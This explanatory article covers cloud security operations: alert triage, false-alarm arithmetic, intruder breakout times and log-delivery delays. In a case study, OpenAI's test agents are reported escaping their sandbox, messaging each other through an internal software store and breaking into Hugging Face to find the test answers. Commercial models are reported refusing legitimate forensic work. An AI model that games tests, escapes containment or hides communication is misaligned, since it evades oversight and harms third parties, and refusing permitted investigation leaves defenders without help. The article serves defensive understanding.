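# Automated detection and containment in cloud security, and human oversight of agents that act in seconds

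## Why does cloud security leave time for a person to judge an alert?

Cloud security means protecting the data, software and computing capacity that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure and uses over the internet. Much of the work is preventive, such as limiting permissions, fixing known flaws promptly and requiring a second factor at login. When prevention fails, somebody has to notice the intruder and shut them out. Larger organisations usually give that job to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch their systems and respond to attacks.

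SOCs developed around a division of labour between software and people. Software searches records of activity on the organisation's systems and flags whatever looks suspicious. A person then decides whether the suspicion is right before anyone switches anything off. This pause is deliberate, because most of what detectors flag can turn out to be harmless, and cutting off a legitimate user or a working service also does damage.

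### From log record to disabled key

Suppose a programmer at an online retailer accidentally publishes code containing an access key, a long password that lets software use the company's cloud account. A stranger finds the key and, at two in the morning, uses it to list the company's stored files and then to create a new user with administrator rights. The cloud provider's systems record the key, operation, time and network address of each request. These records, together with those from individual machines and applications, are the SOC's telemetry.

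Almost all telemetry describes ordinary work, so the current edition of the standard American guide to handling intrusions distinguishes events from incidents. The guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An event is any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy. There are generally so many suspicious events that the guide advises organisations to rely on software to filter them down to a set that people can read.

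The retailer's detector has a rule that matches whenever someone uses a key to create an administrator from a network address that the key has never used before. The stranger's request matches, so the detector raises an alert, a message that some activity may be an attack, which goes into a queue.

An analyst picks up the alert and begins triage, which means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual staffing. Junior "tier 1" analysts do the first pass and send anything complex or severe to tier 2 for deeper investigation. Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that detectors have missed, and tier 4 manages the centre. Our tier 1 analyst looks up who owns the key, whether anyone has filed a request for a change that night, and whether the address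 appears on lists of known attackers. These checks don't settle whether the alert is real, because an engineer repairing an outage from a hotel room would have left much the same records, so she escalates it to tier 2.

Her tier 2 colleague wakes the programmer with a phone call and traces every request made with the key. Then he disables the key and the new administrator account to stop the intrusion from spreading, a step called containment. Remediation, which means removing the intruder and the weakness that let them in, takes longer because someone has to delete whatever the intruder installed, take the key out of the published code and check what else the key gave access to.

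The new account gave the stranger a second foothold. Lateral movement is an intruder's step from the first compromised system or account to another, and breakout time is the time from first access to that step. If the analysts had disabled the key before he created and used the second account, they would have had only the key to shut off and its activity to trace.

Software can take over parts of this work. Many SOCs keep playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps written in advance, and some tools run a playbook automatically when a given alert appears. A newer option is an agent, software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out using tools. A human is "in the loop" if each action needs their approval, and "on the loop" if the software acts while they watch and can intervene.

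### What the cloud changes

Administrators and programs do everything in the cloud through the control plane, the set of interfaces for creating, changing and deleting resources and permissions. They use it even to disconnect a server. For each request, the control plane checks that the credential is valid and has the necessary permission, and a stolen key passes both checks.

This is why the retailer's alert is hard to judge. The stranger made two permitted requests with a working credential, without breaking in or installing a malicious program that a scanner could recognise. He differed from an employee only in the hour, address and order of his requests, and in his purpose, which no log records. Stolen passwords were a problem long before the cloud, but they can give a thief more access there, since one credential may control the machines, the stored data and everybody else's permissions.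 According to Sysdig's *The 555 Benchmark for Cloud Detection and Response*, cloud attacks rely more on abusing human and machine accounts and tampering with the software supply chain than on the older method of exploiting a flaw to run code remotely. Sysdig has an interest in this claim because it sells cloud detection software, but it is easy to see why attackers would want a credential with so much access.

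Every customer of a provider uses the same interfaces, so attackers can script the opening stages of an attack once and reuse the script. This uniformity also helps defenders, who know in advance what form the records will take and can disable a key or replace a machine with a single request. But evidence is short-lived. Sysdig puts the average life of containers and serverless functions, the small, disposable units in which much cloud software runs, at under five minutes. An analyst who arrives after half an hour may find that the machine she wanted to examine no longer exists.

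A containment step is quick to carry out, even when it is a mistake. If the retailer's payment system used the same key as the programmer, disabling that key would stop the checkout. Engineers call everything that an action or failure can affect its blast radius, and it is seldom possible to tell from a key's name how large that is.

### Why a person decides

An alert set off by harmless activity is a false positive. The rule may have matched something unrelated to security, or it may have worked as its author intended, on activity that the organisation has chosen to tolerate, such as an outdated program that an old system still needs. Other alerts come from real attacks that failed. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, a measurement by Yang, Chen and colleagues of the alerts in one working SOC, makes this distinction in its title. All of these alerts can look alike in the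 queue, and only a successful attack calls for cutting anyone off.

Telling an attack from legitimate activity often takes knowledge that only people in the organisation have. An employee might know that the company is moving its data this weekend, that the new contractor works from Lisbon, or that the finance team always exports the whole ledger on the last day of the quarter. Nelson and colleagues note that the owners of systems and data may have valuable insight into which affected assets need attention first, and they list the importance of the asset and the effect on its function among the factors that might govern triage. A SOC could record some of this knowledge in a form a machine can read, but few organisations have recorded all of it.

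Another reason is the harm done by wrongful containment, meaning containment applied to a legitimate user, machine or service. It can stop one employee working for an hour or close a retailer's shop. The NIST guide suggests that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services, which puts some decisions above the SOC. Even when an alert is certainly real, responders may occasionally delay containment to watch the intruder and gather evidence. The guide describes this delay as potentially dangerous and says the response team should discuss it with the legal department beforehand.

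Somebody also has to answer for the outcome. Nelson and colleagues say that most response policies state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that contracts with outside providers should set limits on operational decisions such as immediately deactivating a service. They say organisations "should consider" letting security tools contain incidents automatically, for example by quarantining malicious software or halting an infected container. They firmly recommend letting human handlers choose and perform containment by hand, instead of the automatic measures or alongside them. Human approval is worth little if the person approving knows nothing about the case. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, makes this point about analysts who approve automated decisions without context, and calls the practice a liability.

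### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Attacks are rare among the events that a SOC records, so even a tiny error rate on ordinary events yields more false alerts than true ones. This causes the strain on human triage and much of the need for it. People tend to overlook how rare attacks are, an error that statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) worked out the consequences for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

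Take a company whose systems produce a million events a day, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile events and misfires on 0.1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. In a day it raises about 10 true alerts (0.99 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any one alert is real:

P(attack given alert) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

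That is just under 1%. Assuming an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, the day's 1,010 alerts take about 168 hours. The company would need 21 analysts working eight-hour days, or seven on duty around the clock, with no breaks or weekends off. At five minutes per alert, it would still need ten or eleven analysts. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that wages account for 80% of SOC budgets.

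If the software contained everything it flagged without human review, it would make about 1,000 wrongful containments a day and 10 correct ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, explains that a firm pays heavily for false alarms if it acts on every signal, but gets no benefit from its detector if it ignores the signals. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. Firms ordinarily handle the same problem with human triage, which takes hours of analysts' time and gives an intruder some minutes to act, but avoids the thousand mistakes.

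Axelsson's figures are for a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real. Raising that share to 66% requires a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would be real. How far an analyst can trust an alarm therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the share of intrusions detected. At the larger company above, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 harmless events would produce about 10 false alerts a day alongside the 10 true ones, and a single analyst could clear them all in a morning.

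Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security analyst will tolerate, so he used research from power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. His model, like the example above, evaluates each event or small group of records separately. Real SOCs combine related events into one alert, so the thousand in that example would shrink somewhat. But he saw no reason to expect the ratio to improve with time, since faster computers write more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

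A SOC can reduce needless work to a degree by writing better rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in SOCs, traces much of this work to avoidable habits, such as writing rules that do not limit repeated alerts or do not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Better rule design reduced the workload at one SOC without loss of coverage. But rules that match a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which practitioners believe will catch more attacks, also made significantly more work. Some false positives are unavoidable when a SOC looks for attacks that nobody has described exactly.

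### How the allowance became a target

People once had ample time to judge an alert. NIST's previous guide, published in August 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons informed the next round of preparation. Analysis came before containment. Nelson and colleagues later wrote that incidents were relatively rare and narrow at the time, and that response and recovery usually finished "within a day or two".

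The 2025 revision replaces the circular model with six continuing functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. Organizations use lessons from all six to make improvements as soon as they learn them. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Under the guidance, handlers should set the pace for each incident by its scope, likely impact, urgency and the resources available, rather than take incidents in order of arrival.

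CrowdStrike, a security software vendor, calculated an average breakout time of 1 hour and 58 minutes for the intrusions it tracked in 2017. Its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) promoted a "1-10-60 rule" to beat that figure, allowing one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 minutes to investigate it and one hour to remediate it. These steps total 71 minutes, 47 fewer than the average breakout time. The company conceded that this would sometimes be too slow, notably against Russian state groups.

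The middle figure allows time for a person. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) says that a human analyst assesses the activity within those 10 minutes. The rule is for intruders at a keyboard, often using valid credentials, whose activity has to be judged in context. The paper adds that the rule was never meant for blocking malicious programs, which the company's software does without waiting for anyone. By 2021, many organisations had adopted the rule as a performance measure, and some had written it into contracts with outside security firms.

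CrowdStrike has been inconsistent, however, about what should happen in the last hour. In 2019 the task was to "remediate"; in 2021 it was to isolate or remediate; in CrowdStrike's *How to Contain an Incident* it is to eradicate the threat. Isolating a machine takes one command, but fully removing an intruder can take weeks, so the target is realistic only if it means containment. Organisations were far from meeting it under either definition. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* reports that organisations in CrowdStrike's own 2019 survey needed 162 hours on average to detect, triage, investigate and contain an incident, and 31 hours to contain one that they had already detected.

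For the cloud, Sysdig (2023) launched a tighter standard in October 2023, the 5/5/5 benchmark: five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to correlate and understand the signals, and five minutes to respond. The company based it on its finding that cloud attacks take about ten minutes, but it has defined those ten minutes inconsistently. The benchmark paper counts from when the attacker finds an exploitable asset, whereas Sysdig's *The /555 Guide for CISOs* counts from first network access to harm to the business. The benchmark's intervals add up to ten minutes and five seconds, and the paper requires defenders only to "initiate" a response in the last five minutes, so a team that used all the time allowed would be starting to act just as the average attack ended. Sysdig was still promoting the same times in 2026, as an answer to attackers who use AI.

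The benchmark leaves little for a person to do in the middle interval. Sysdig advises automating triage so that software gathers the full context within five minutes of the first relevant alert, with as little manual effort as possible. An analyst who gets the case at the end of those five minutes has no time left in that interval to read it.

A person can judge an alert before containment only if detection, triage and containment together take less time than the intruder needs. Under both targets, the analyst has the time left after allowing for detection and containment. With a breakout time of 118 minutes, one minute for detection and an hour for containment, triage could take up to 57 minutes. With a ten-minute attack, five seconds for detection and five minutes for containment, it could take up to 4 minutes and 55 seconds, including the time the alert waits in the queue.

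## How quickly do intruders move, and where do defenders lose time?

The 1-10-60 rule could leave an analyst 57 minutes for triage because intruders in 2017 took almost two hours to break out. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for 2025 at 29 minutes. It reports this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65). The fastest breakout it has ever observed took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving within four minutes of first access.

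The average intruder moves on after 29 minutes, so a SOC that used all 71 minutes of the rule would finish 42 minutes too late. If detection takes one minute and disabling a single key takes another, an analyst has 27 minutes to investigate the average intrusion, but in the fastest intrusion the analyst would not have time to open the alert.

### What a breakout time measures

CrowdStrike's 29-minute average covers only what it calls eCrime, meaning break-ins for money rather than on behalf of a government. Its 2017 average of 118 minutes does not seem to have been limited to eCrime, so part of the drop could come from a different mix of intruders. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these intrusions, and it used the figures to argue that security teams must become faster than their adversaries.

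CrowdStrike's average also leaves out intruders whom a SOC shut out at the first machine, because they had no breakout to time. Suppose three intruders would have moved on after 10, 30 and 80 minutes, an average of 40. If the SOC contains every intrusion after an hour, the third intruder never moves, and the recorded average is 20. Faster defenders could therefore lower the published average even if no intruder had sped up. The size of this effect is hard to judge because CrowdStrike's announcement does not give the number of intrusions behind the average or the spread of the times.

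CrowdStrike attributes the acceleration to AI, and reports that intruders who use AI increased their operations by 89% in a year. But the same announcement describes intruders who come in through trusted accounts and cloud services, which would also make them faster, since a working password leaves them fewer defenses to break. Intrusions aimed at the cloud rose by 37%, but the announcement gives no separate breakout time for them. A cloud customer may well have less than 29 minutes to respond, because breakout time runs only until lateral movement, and a thief whose stolen key already opens the stored data can do the damage without moving to another system.

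A SOC can't set a containment target from the average alone, because it needs to know what share of intruders have moved by each minute. Suppose that five of ten intruders moved after 5 minutes, four after 30 and one after 145. The average is 29 minutes, the same as if all ten had moved after exactly 29. A SOC that contains every intrusion within 20 minutes would be in time for only five intruders in the first case, but for all ten in the second. The record of 27 seconds shows that a process that waits for a person can't cover every case, but one case doesn't show how often intruders move that fast. The record can also only get faster as the company collects more cases, even if the typical intruder doesn't.

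Breakout time measures only how fast the intruder moves. A SOC that notices an intrusion in three minutes and one that takes three days may both have faced a 29-minute breakout. Finding where defenders lose time requires following individual cases.

### Eight minutes in an Amazon account

Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an intrusion that their team at Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working access keys in publicly readable storage on Amazon Web Services. The keys belonged to a user that the victim had probably created so that a program could automate tasks with AI models. The intruder had administrator rights eight minutes after taking the keys.

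Brucato and Clark give the order of events but few times, so several rows of the table cover the same eight minutes. Here, a function is a small program that the provider runs on request, and a role is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on for a session.

| When | What the intruder did | What the SOC could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Made requests with the stolen key | A known user whose network address changed with every request |
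| Minutes 0–8 | Listed resources and looked for administrators | A burst of read-only requests, which this user had permission to make |
| Minutes 0–8 | Tried to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin" | Refused requests |
| Minutes 0–8 | Replaced the code of an existing function three times and raised its time limit from 3 to 30 seconds | Changes to a function, also within this user's permissions |
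| Minute 8 | Ran the function, which created a new access key for an administrator | A new administrator key, created by a function instead of a person |
| Later | Took on six roles, took over existing users and created a new administrator | Chains of role changes, and administrator rights for a user that had just appeared |
| Later | Copied secrets, logs, program code and stored files | One administrator reading from many services |
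| Later | Checked that the logging of AI model use was off, then used nine models | Sudden use of many models at the victim's expense |
| Later | Failed five times to start a very large machine, then rented a smaller one at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes | Capacity errors, then an expensive machine of a kind suited to training AI models |

Sysdig has detection rules for many of these steps, including changes to a function's code, new access keys and bursts of listing requests. But an analyst might still not have understood the alerts in time. Developers routinely change function code, inventory tools list resources in bulk, and the refused requests could have come from a badly configured script. The first step that would have been hard to mistake for legitimate activity was a function creating an access key for an administrator, and by then the intruder had what he wanted.

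A team that started its clock at the first request and used all the time allowed by Sysdig's own 5/5/5 benchmark would have begun to respond after 10 minutes and 5 seconds, about two minutes too late. Disabling the stolen key at that point would not have removed the intruder, who already held the new one. Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack by adding five users to 14 sessions in which the intruder took on one of six roles, so there were 11 distinct users and roles. Before the eighth minute a defender had only one key to disable, but a slower defender had to find all of the identities, because the intruder could get back in with any one of them.

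Cutting off the intruder's access earlier would have required acting on weaker evidence, such as the burst of listing requests. It would also have stopped any program that depended on that user. The intruder eventually lost access before he could deploy another backdoor, which he had prepared in the victim's storage.

### The evidence that AI was used

Brucato and Clark believe the intruder used language models to survey the account, write malicious code and make decisions during the attack. Their evidence is circumstantial and supports some of these claims better than others.

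The evidence is strongest for AI-written code. A script that the intruder stored in the account tries to download training software from an Anthropic address on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that does not exist. Language models often invent plausible references like this, and a person typing from memory would be less likely to. The code for the hijacked function also suggests AI, because it has thorough error handling and explanatory comments and the intruder produced it quickly. A careful programmer might have written the same code or prepared it beforehand. However, the comments are in Serbian and the code names a user in the victim's account, so a person or a model adapted it during the attack.

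The intruder also tried to enter accounts that did not belong to the victim, including two numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321. Brucato and Clark think a model hallucinated these numbers. Sample code also uses placeholders like these, so a person who copied some in a hurry would have made the same mistake. One session was named "claude-session", which could have come from an AI tool or from someone who wanted the victim's access to Claude models.

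None of this establishes that a model chose the steps. Someone who asked a chatbot for scripts and ran them by hand would have left most of the same traces. The difference would have mattered little to the SOC during the attack, since it had eight minutes either way. But it matters for predicting how common such attacks will become, and the case is weaker evidence for that than its title suggests.

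### A weekend at Hugging Face

AI's role is much less in doubt in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models, running as agents, used a chain of software flaws, exposed credentials and excessive permissions to escape the test environment and enter Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the answers to the test. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, called this the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack. That may depend on the definition, because Fortune (2026) had reported a week earlier that Sysdig claimed to have documented an autonomous ransomware attack that same month.

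Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. According to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That period includes their escape and their preparations elsewhere, and they were inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days of it.

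*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, lists the agents' recovered actions by day: 3,779 on Thursday, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. About two thirds fell on the weekend, and on Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds.

The intrusion as a whole was not especially quick. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one part of the platform to administering several clusters (groups of machines managed together). On noze's timeline, they had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC on Saturday and administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43. A responder who had known at 19:53 what was happening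 would have had almost three hours to prevent them from gaining those rights.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model triaged the company's telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. Accounts of what went wrong next differ somewhat. noze's summary says that several layers of the security system produced signals, but the alert was not given the severity it deserved and the signals were not pieced together while the attack was running. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the software correlated the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, wrote for the training organisation SANS that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. In all three accounts, the telemetry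 contained signs of the intrusion, but no responder treated them as urgent in time.

Single signals could easily look minor because most of the actions led nowhere, and the few that worked were hidden among the failures. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends detection that correlates activity across systems instead of triaging alerts one at a time. Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials, because an alert from a credential that no employee has reason to use needs little triage.

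In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not say how long the alert waited, but the dates show that it was at most about two and a half days. The agents entered on Saturday. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday. On noze's timeline, the last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut network access. The agents had administrator rights across the clusters for the last 39 and a half hours of those two and a half days. Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, but that is the day of the public disclosure.

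Afterwards Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal triggers an urgent call or message to whoever is on duty within minutes, on any day of the week. The change suggests that a severe alert on a Saturday could previously wait. It is only a partial remedy because it covers only signals that the software rates severe, and by at least one account the software had failed to rate severity correctly.

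The confirmed damage was limited for an intrusion of this depth. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The customer content they reached consisted of answers to security tests in five datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models users download.

### The time spent on the investigation

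During the weekend, Hugging Face's staff had only their own platform's telemetry, which contained the effects of some of the 17,600 actions. While fighting the intrusion, the company retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and most of the record of those actions comes from these logs.

The recovered logs were impractical to analyze by hand, so Hugging Face used language-model agents to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours, while such work usually takes days. No outsider has checked that comparison, but the task did suit software. The intruding agents had encoded much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs. The investigators found the rest by working out the encoding.

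Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The models refused because the requests contained large amounts of real attack code and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. noze names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. None of the accounts gives a figure for the time lost. The Cloud Security Alliance now advises organisations to test a model of this kind before an incident and keep it ready.

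The delay caused by the refusals mainly prolonged remediation, because investigators read these logs to find out how far the intrusion had gone and which credentials to replace. It does not explain why the agents had the weekend to operate. During remediation, according to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not distinguish the test code that the agents had left behind from real tools for hiding in a system.

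### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, a week after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, though it had received warnings well before then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also treats the breach as a failure of incident response. The dates in OpenAI's technical report largely support both accounts.

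On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders had time to investigate and correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, in which the agents were using an internal software store to leave one another messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity grew until it knocked the software store offline late on 4 July. The next alert came on 5 July, and this time responders found that the agents had gained administrator rights over the store. The responders took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about. Both days fell on a weekend, but that does not seem to have slowed the response. However, OpenAI had contained only the damaged server, not the agents. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the public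 internet through a different flaw.

OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not at this point know about the message board or understand its importance. One internal team had observed agents using it around 26 May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. People in the company had therefore known about the board for about six weeks, but the information had not reached those who could have ordered a broader halt.

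*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Straits Times article with reporting by Reuters, describes an earlier sign that was discovered only later. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. He called OpenAI's failure to notice this a missed opportunity to prevent the July attack. It may have been, but the researchers who reviewed his evidence found no sign that the probing had succeeded, and a few strange files are easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight. OpenAI's responders had far more evidence in June.

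The last delay began when Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July (Willison, following the talk, gives 16 July), but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On Sunday 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests in OpenAI's research systems, and its staff again traced the activity to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's software store and the outside account the agents had used for storage. The companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

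OpenAI moved quickly once its staff understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and found and shut down a remaining version from the same family on 29 July.

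### Which delays faster software would have shortened

At OpenAI, most of the lost time was in triage and escalation. The tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and people investigated each of them. Detection was weaker between the last two alerts, since nothing stopped the agents in the eleven days after they reached the internet on 8 July. But a faster detector in June would only have sent the same alert sooner to staff who then decided to let the run continue. A standing rule to halt the test after any unexpected network scan would have changed that outcome, whether a person or a program applied it. A mistaken halt would do little harm, since it would delay some research but shut out no customer. The delay in the three days after 17 July arose because the two companies did not share what they had seen. If OpenAI had asked which addresses and accounts Hugging Face had seen,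 as well as whether its own data was safe, it might have recognised its own server then.

Hugging Face lost the weekend between the alert and the response. Its software had picked up signals, but the sources disagree about whether the failure was in triage (rating them) or escalation (passing them on). In either case, a phone call would have been fast enough. The intruder took 13 hours to get from first running code to controlling several clusters, so a responder could have taken two hours to wake up and read the logs and still have been early, provided the alert came near the start.

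Automatic containment could have acted without waking anyone, but only if the software had rated the alert correctly. A SOC normally requires stronger evidence to let software isolate a production machine than to let it call an engineer. If Hugging Face's system rated the signals too low for a call, it would probably not have triggered containment either. If the rating was right and only the notification failed, automatic containment might have prevented most of the weekend's delay.

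The Amazon case is the one in which a person would have been too slow even if alerted instantly. The signs were detectable, but an analyst had less than eight minutes to triage them, which meant connecting several permitted requests, and the clearest sign came last. Software could have disabled the administrator's new key within seconds of its creation. Disabling it by mistake would have done little harm, since hardly anything legitimate can depend on a key that is a few seconds old.

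## How does software detect an intrusion without an analyst?

Before software could disable the administrator key that the Amazon intruder created in the eighth minute, a record of the request to create it had to reach a detector, match a rule and look suspicious enough to justify an alert. These steps make up a detection pipeline, and delivering the record is often the slowest.

Many of the timings below come from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), in which Canale tested a pipeline design he had proposed himself. He ran real detection software on the logs of an invented 200-person company, modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The processing times are therefore measurements, but the attacks and everyday activity are simulated.

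### A sensor on the machine

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, and each request is a system call. A sensor inside the operating system can record the call as it happens, along with the program that made it. If a web server that has only ever served pages starts a command shell, that one call is enough to trigger an alert. Canale measured the time to compare an event with 29 patterns of this kind at about a microsecond.

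Detection takes longer if the sensor sends its records elsewhere for analysis. Microsoft says its collector for machines on Azure, its cloud service, batches records and uploads most of them in under a minute. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* gives a detection time of "minutes" for threats in containers. For one container service, Google's monitoring process can take up to a minute to start. Sergej Epp, Sysdig's security chief, says in Computer Weekly's *Hackbots biggest cloud security risk, slashing attack times to minutes* that 60% of containers run for less than a minute. Some could therefore finish before such a process was ready. Epp recommends putting a sensor in every container, a product Sysdig sells. He also thinks it impractical to store more than about 20% of the data available from containers, so somebody has to choose in advance what to keep.

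These sensors miss an intruder who works from his own computer with a stolen key, because he makes no system calls on the victim's machines. His requests go to the provider's control plane, and the SOC depends on the provider for a record of them.

### Waiting for the provider's log

The customer receives control-plane records some time after the provider has handled the request. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, Microsoft and Google Cloud give these times:

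| Provider | What the customer receives | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Control-plane records (CloudTrail) | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed |
| Microsoft | Control-plane records (Azure activity log) | 3 to 20 minutes |
| Microsoft | Records of operations within a resource, such as a database | Usually 3 to 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud | A finished finding from its log-based detector | Generally under 15 minutes |

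AWS delivers its records in batches, which helps keep the service reliable in unusual conditions, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's help forum. Microsoft also gives an average of less than 10 seconds for taking in log data. That is much shorter than the times in the table because it covers only the last stage, after the record has reached Microsoft's collection point.

Log delivery time limits how fast "machine speed" detection can be. At AWS's average, the record of the new administrator key would have reached the victim in about the thirteenth minute, and even an instant detector could not have flagged the key sooner. The record of the intruder's first request would have arrived in the fifth minute, leaving three minutes to act on a single request that looked legitimate. In CrowdStrike's 27-second breakout, the intruder would have moved on long before any record arrived.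 Detection from these logs also cannot meet Sysdig's five-second target, since the average delivery takes 60 times as long.

The minimum delay before detection depends partly on the route an event record takes from the cloud provider to the detection software. Tracebit, a security vendor, says that its software processes an event within seconds and that most of its delay is the wait for CloudTrail to deliver files to storage. The company lists other routes, including Amazon's EventBridge service. A SOC can reduce the minimum delay by finding a faster route, but it still can't act before the provider passes the record on.

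Some records never arrive because the customer has not selected them. AWS distinguishes management events, such as creating a key, from data events, such as operations on stored files, and delivers only the events that match the customer's settings. If a company leaves out data events, CloudTrail will not deliver records of a thief copying its files.

### Rules and baselines

The software checks each arriving record against a set of rules. The retailer's rule needed only one event, the creation of an administrator from an unfamiliar address. Other rules count events over time. One of Canale's rules looks for five refused requests in ten minutes, which might have caught the Amazon intruder guessing at role names. In Sentinel, a Microsoft service that collects logs and searches them for attacks, a scheduled rule is a saved query that produces an alert when the number of results passes a threshold.

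Running queries at intervals delays detection. When Canale released alerts immediately, the median time to detect an attack was 3 seconds. It rose to 260 seconds when he released the same alerts every five minutes, and to 2,330 seconds (about 39 minutes) when he released them every hour. The 3-second median depends on records arriving almost at once. For an AWS customer who relies on CloudTrail files, detection takes about five minutes longer.

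A rule that runs at intervals can also miss an event entirely if the record arrives late. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and searches the last five minutes of events. If an intruder acts at 12:04 but the record arrives at 12:06, the 12:05 run is too early to find it, and the 12:10 run searches only for events since 12:05. Microsoft warns customers about this problem, and says Sentinel's ordinary scheduled rules wait five minutes for late records, while its "near-real-time" rules run every minute and wait two. One rule from Elastic, another security vendor, runs every five minutes but searches the last nine, so it can find a record that arrives up to four minutes late.

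Rules that connect several events are slower. According to Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, Google SecOps, a service similar to Sentinel, typically evaluates a rule about one event within five minutes of the record's arrival, but runs most rules about several events every ten minutes or every hour. If one of the events arrives an hour late, the alert may not come until a catch-up run about four hours after the main one. A missing time zone can cause the same delay, because the software interprets 10:00 in New York as 10:00 UTC and treats a record that arrived promptly as five hours old.

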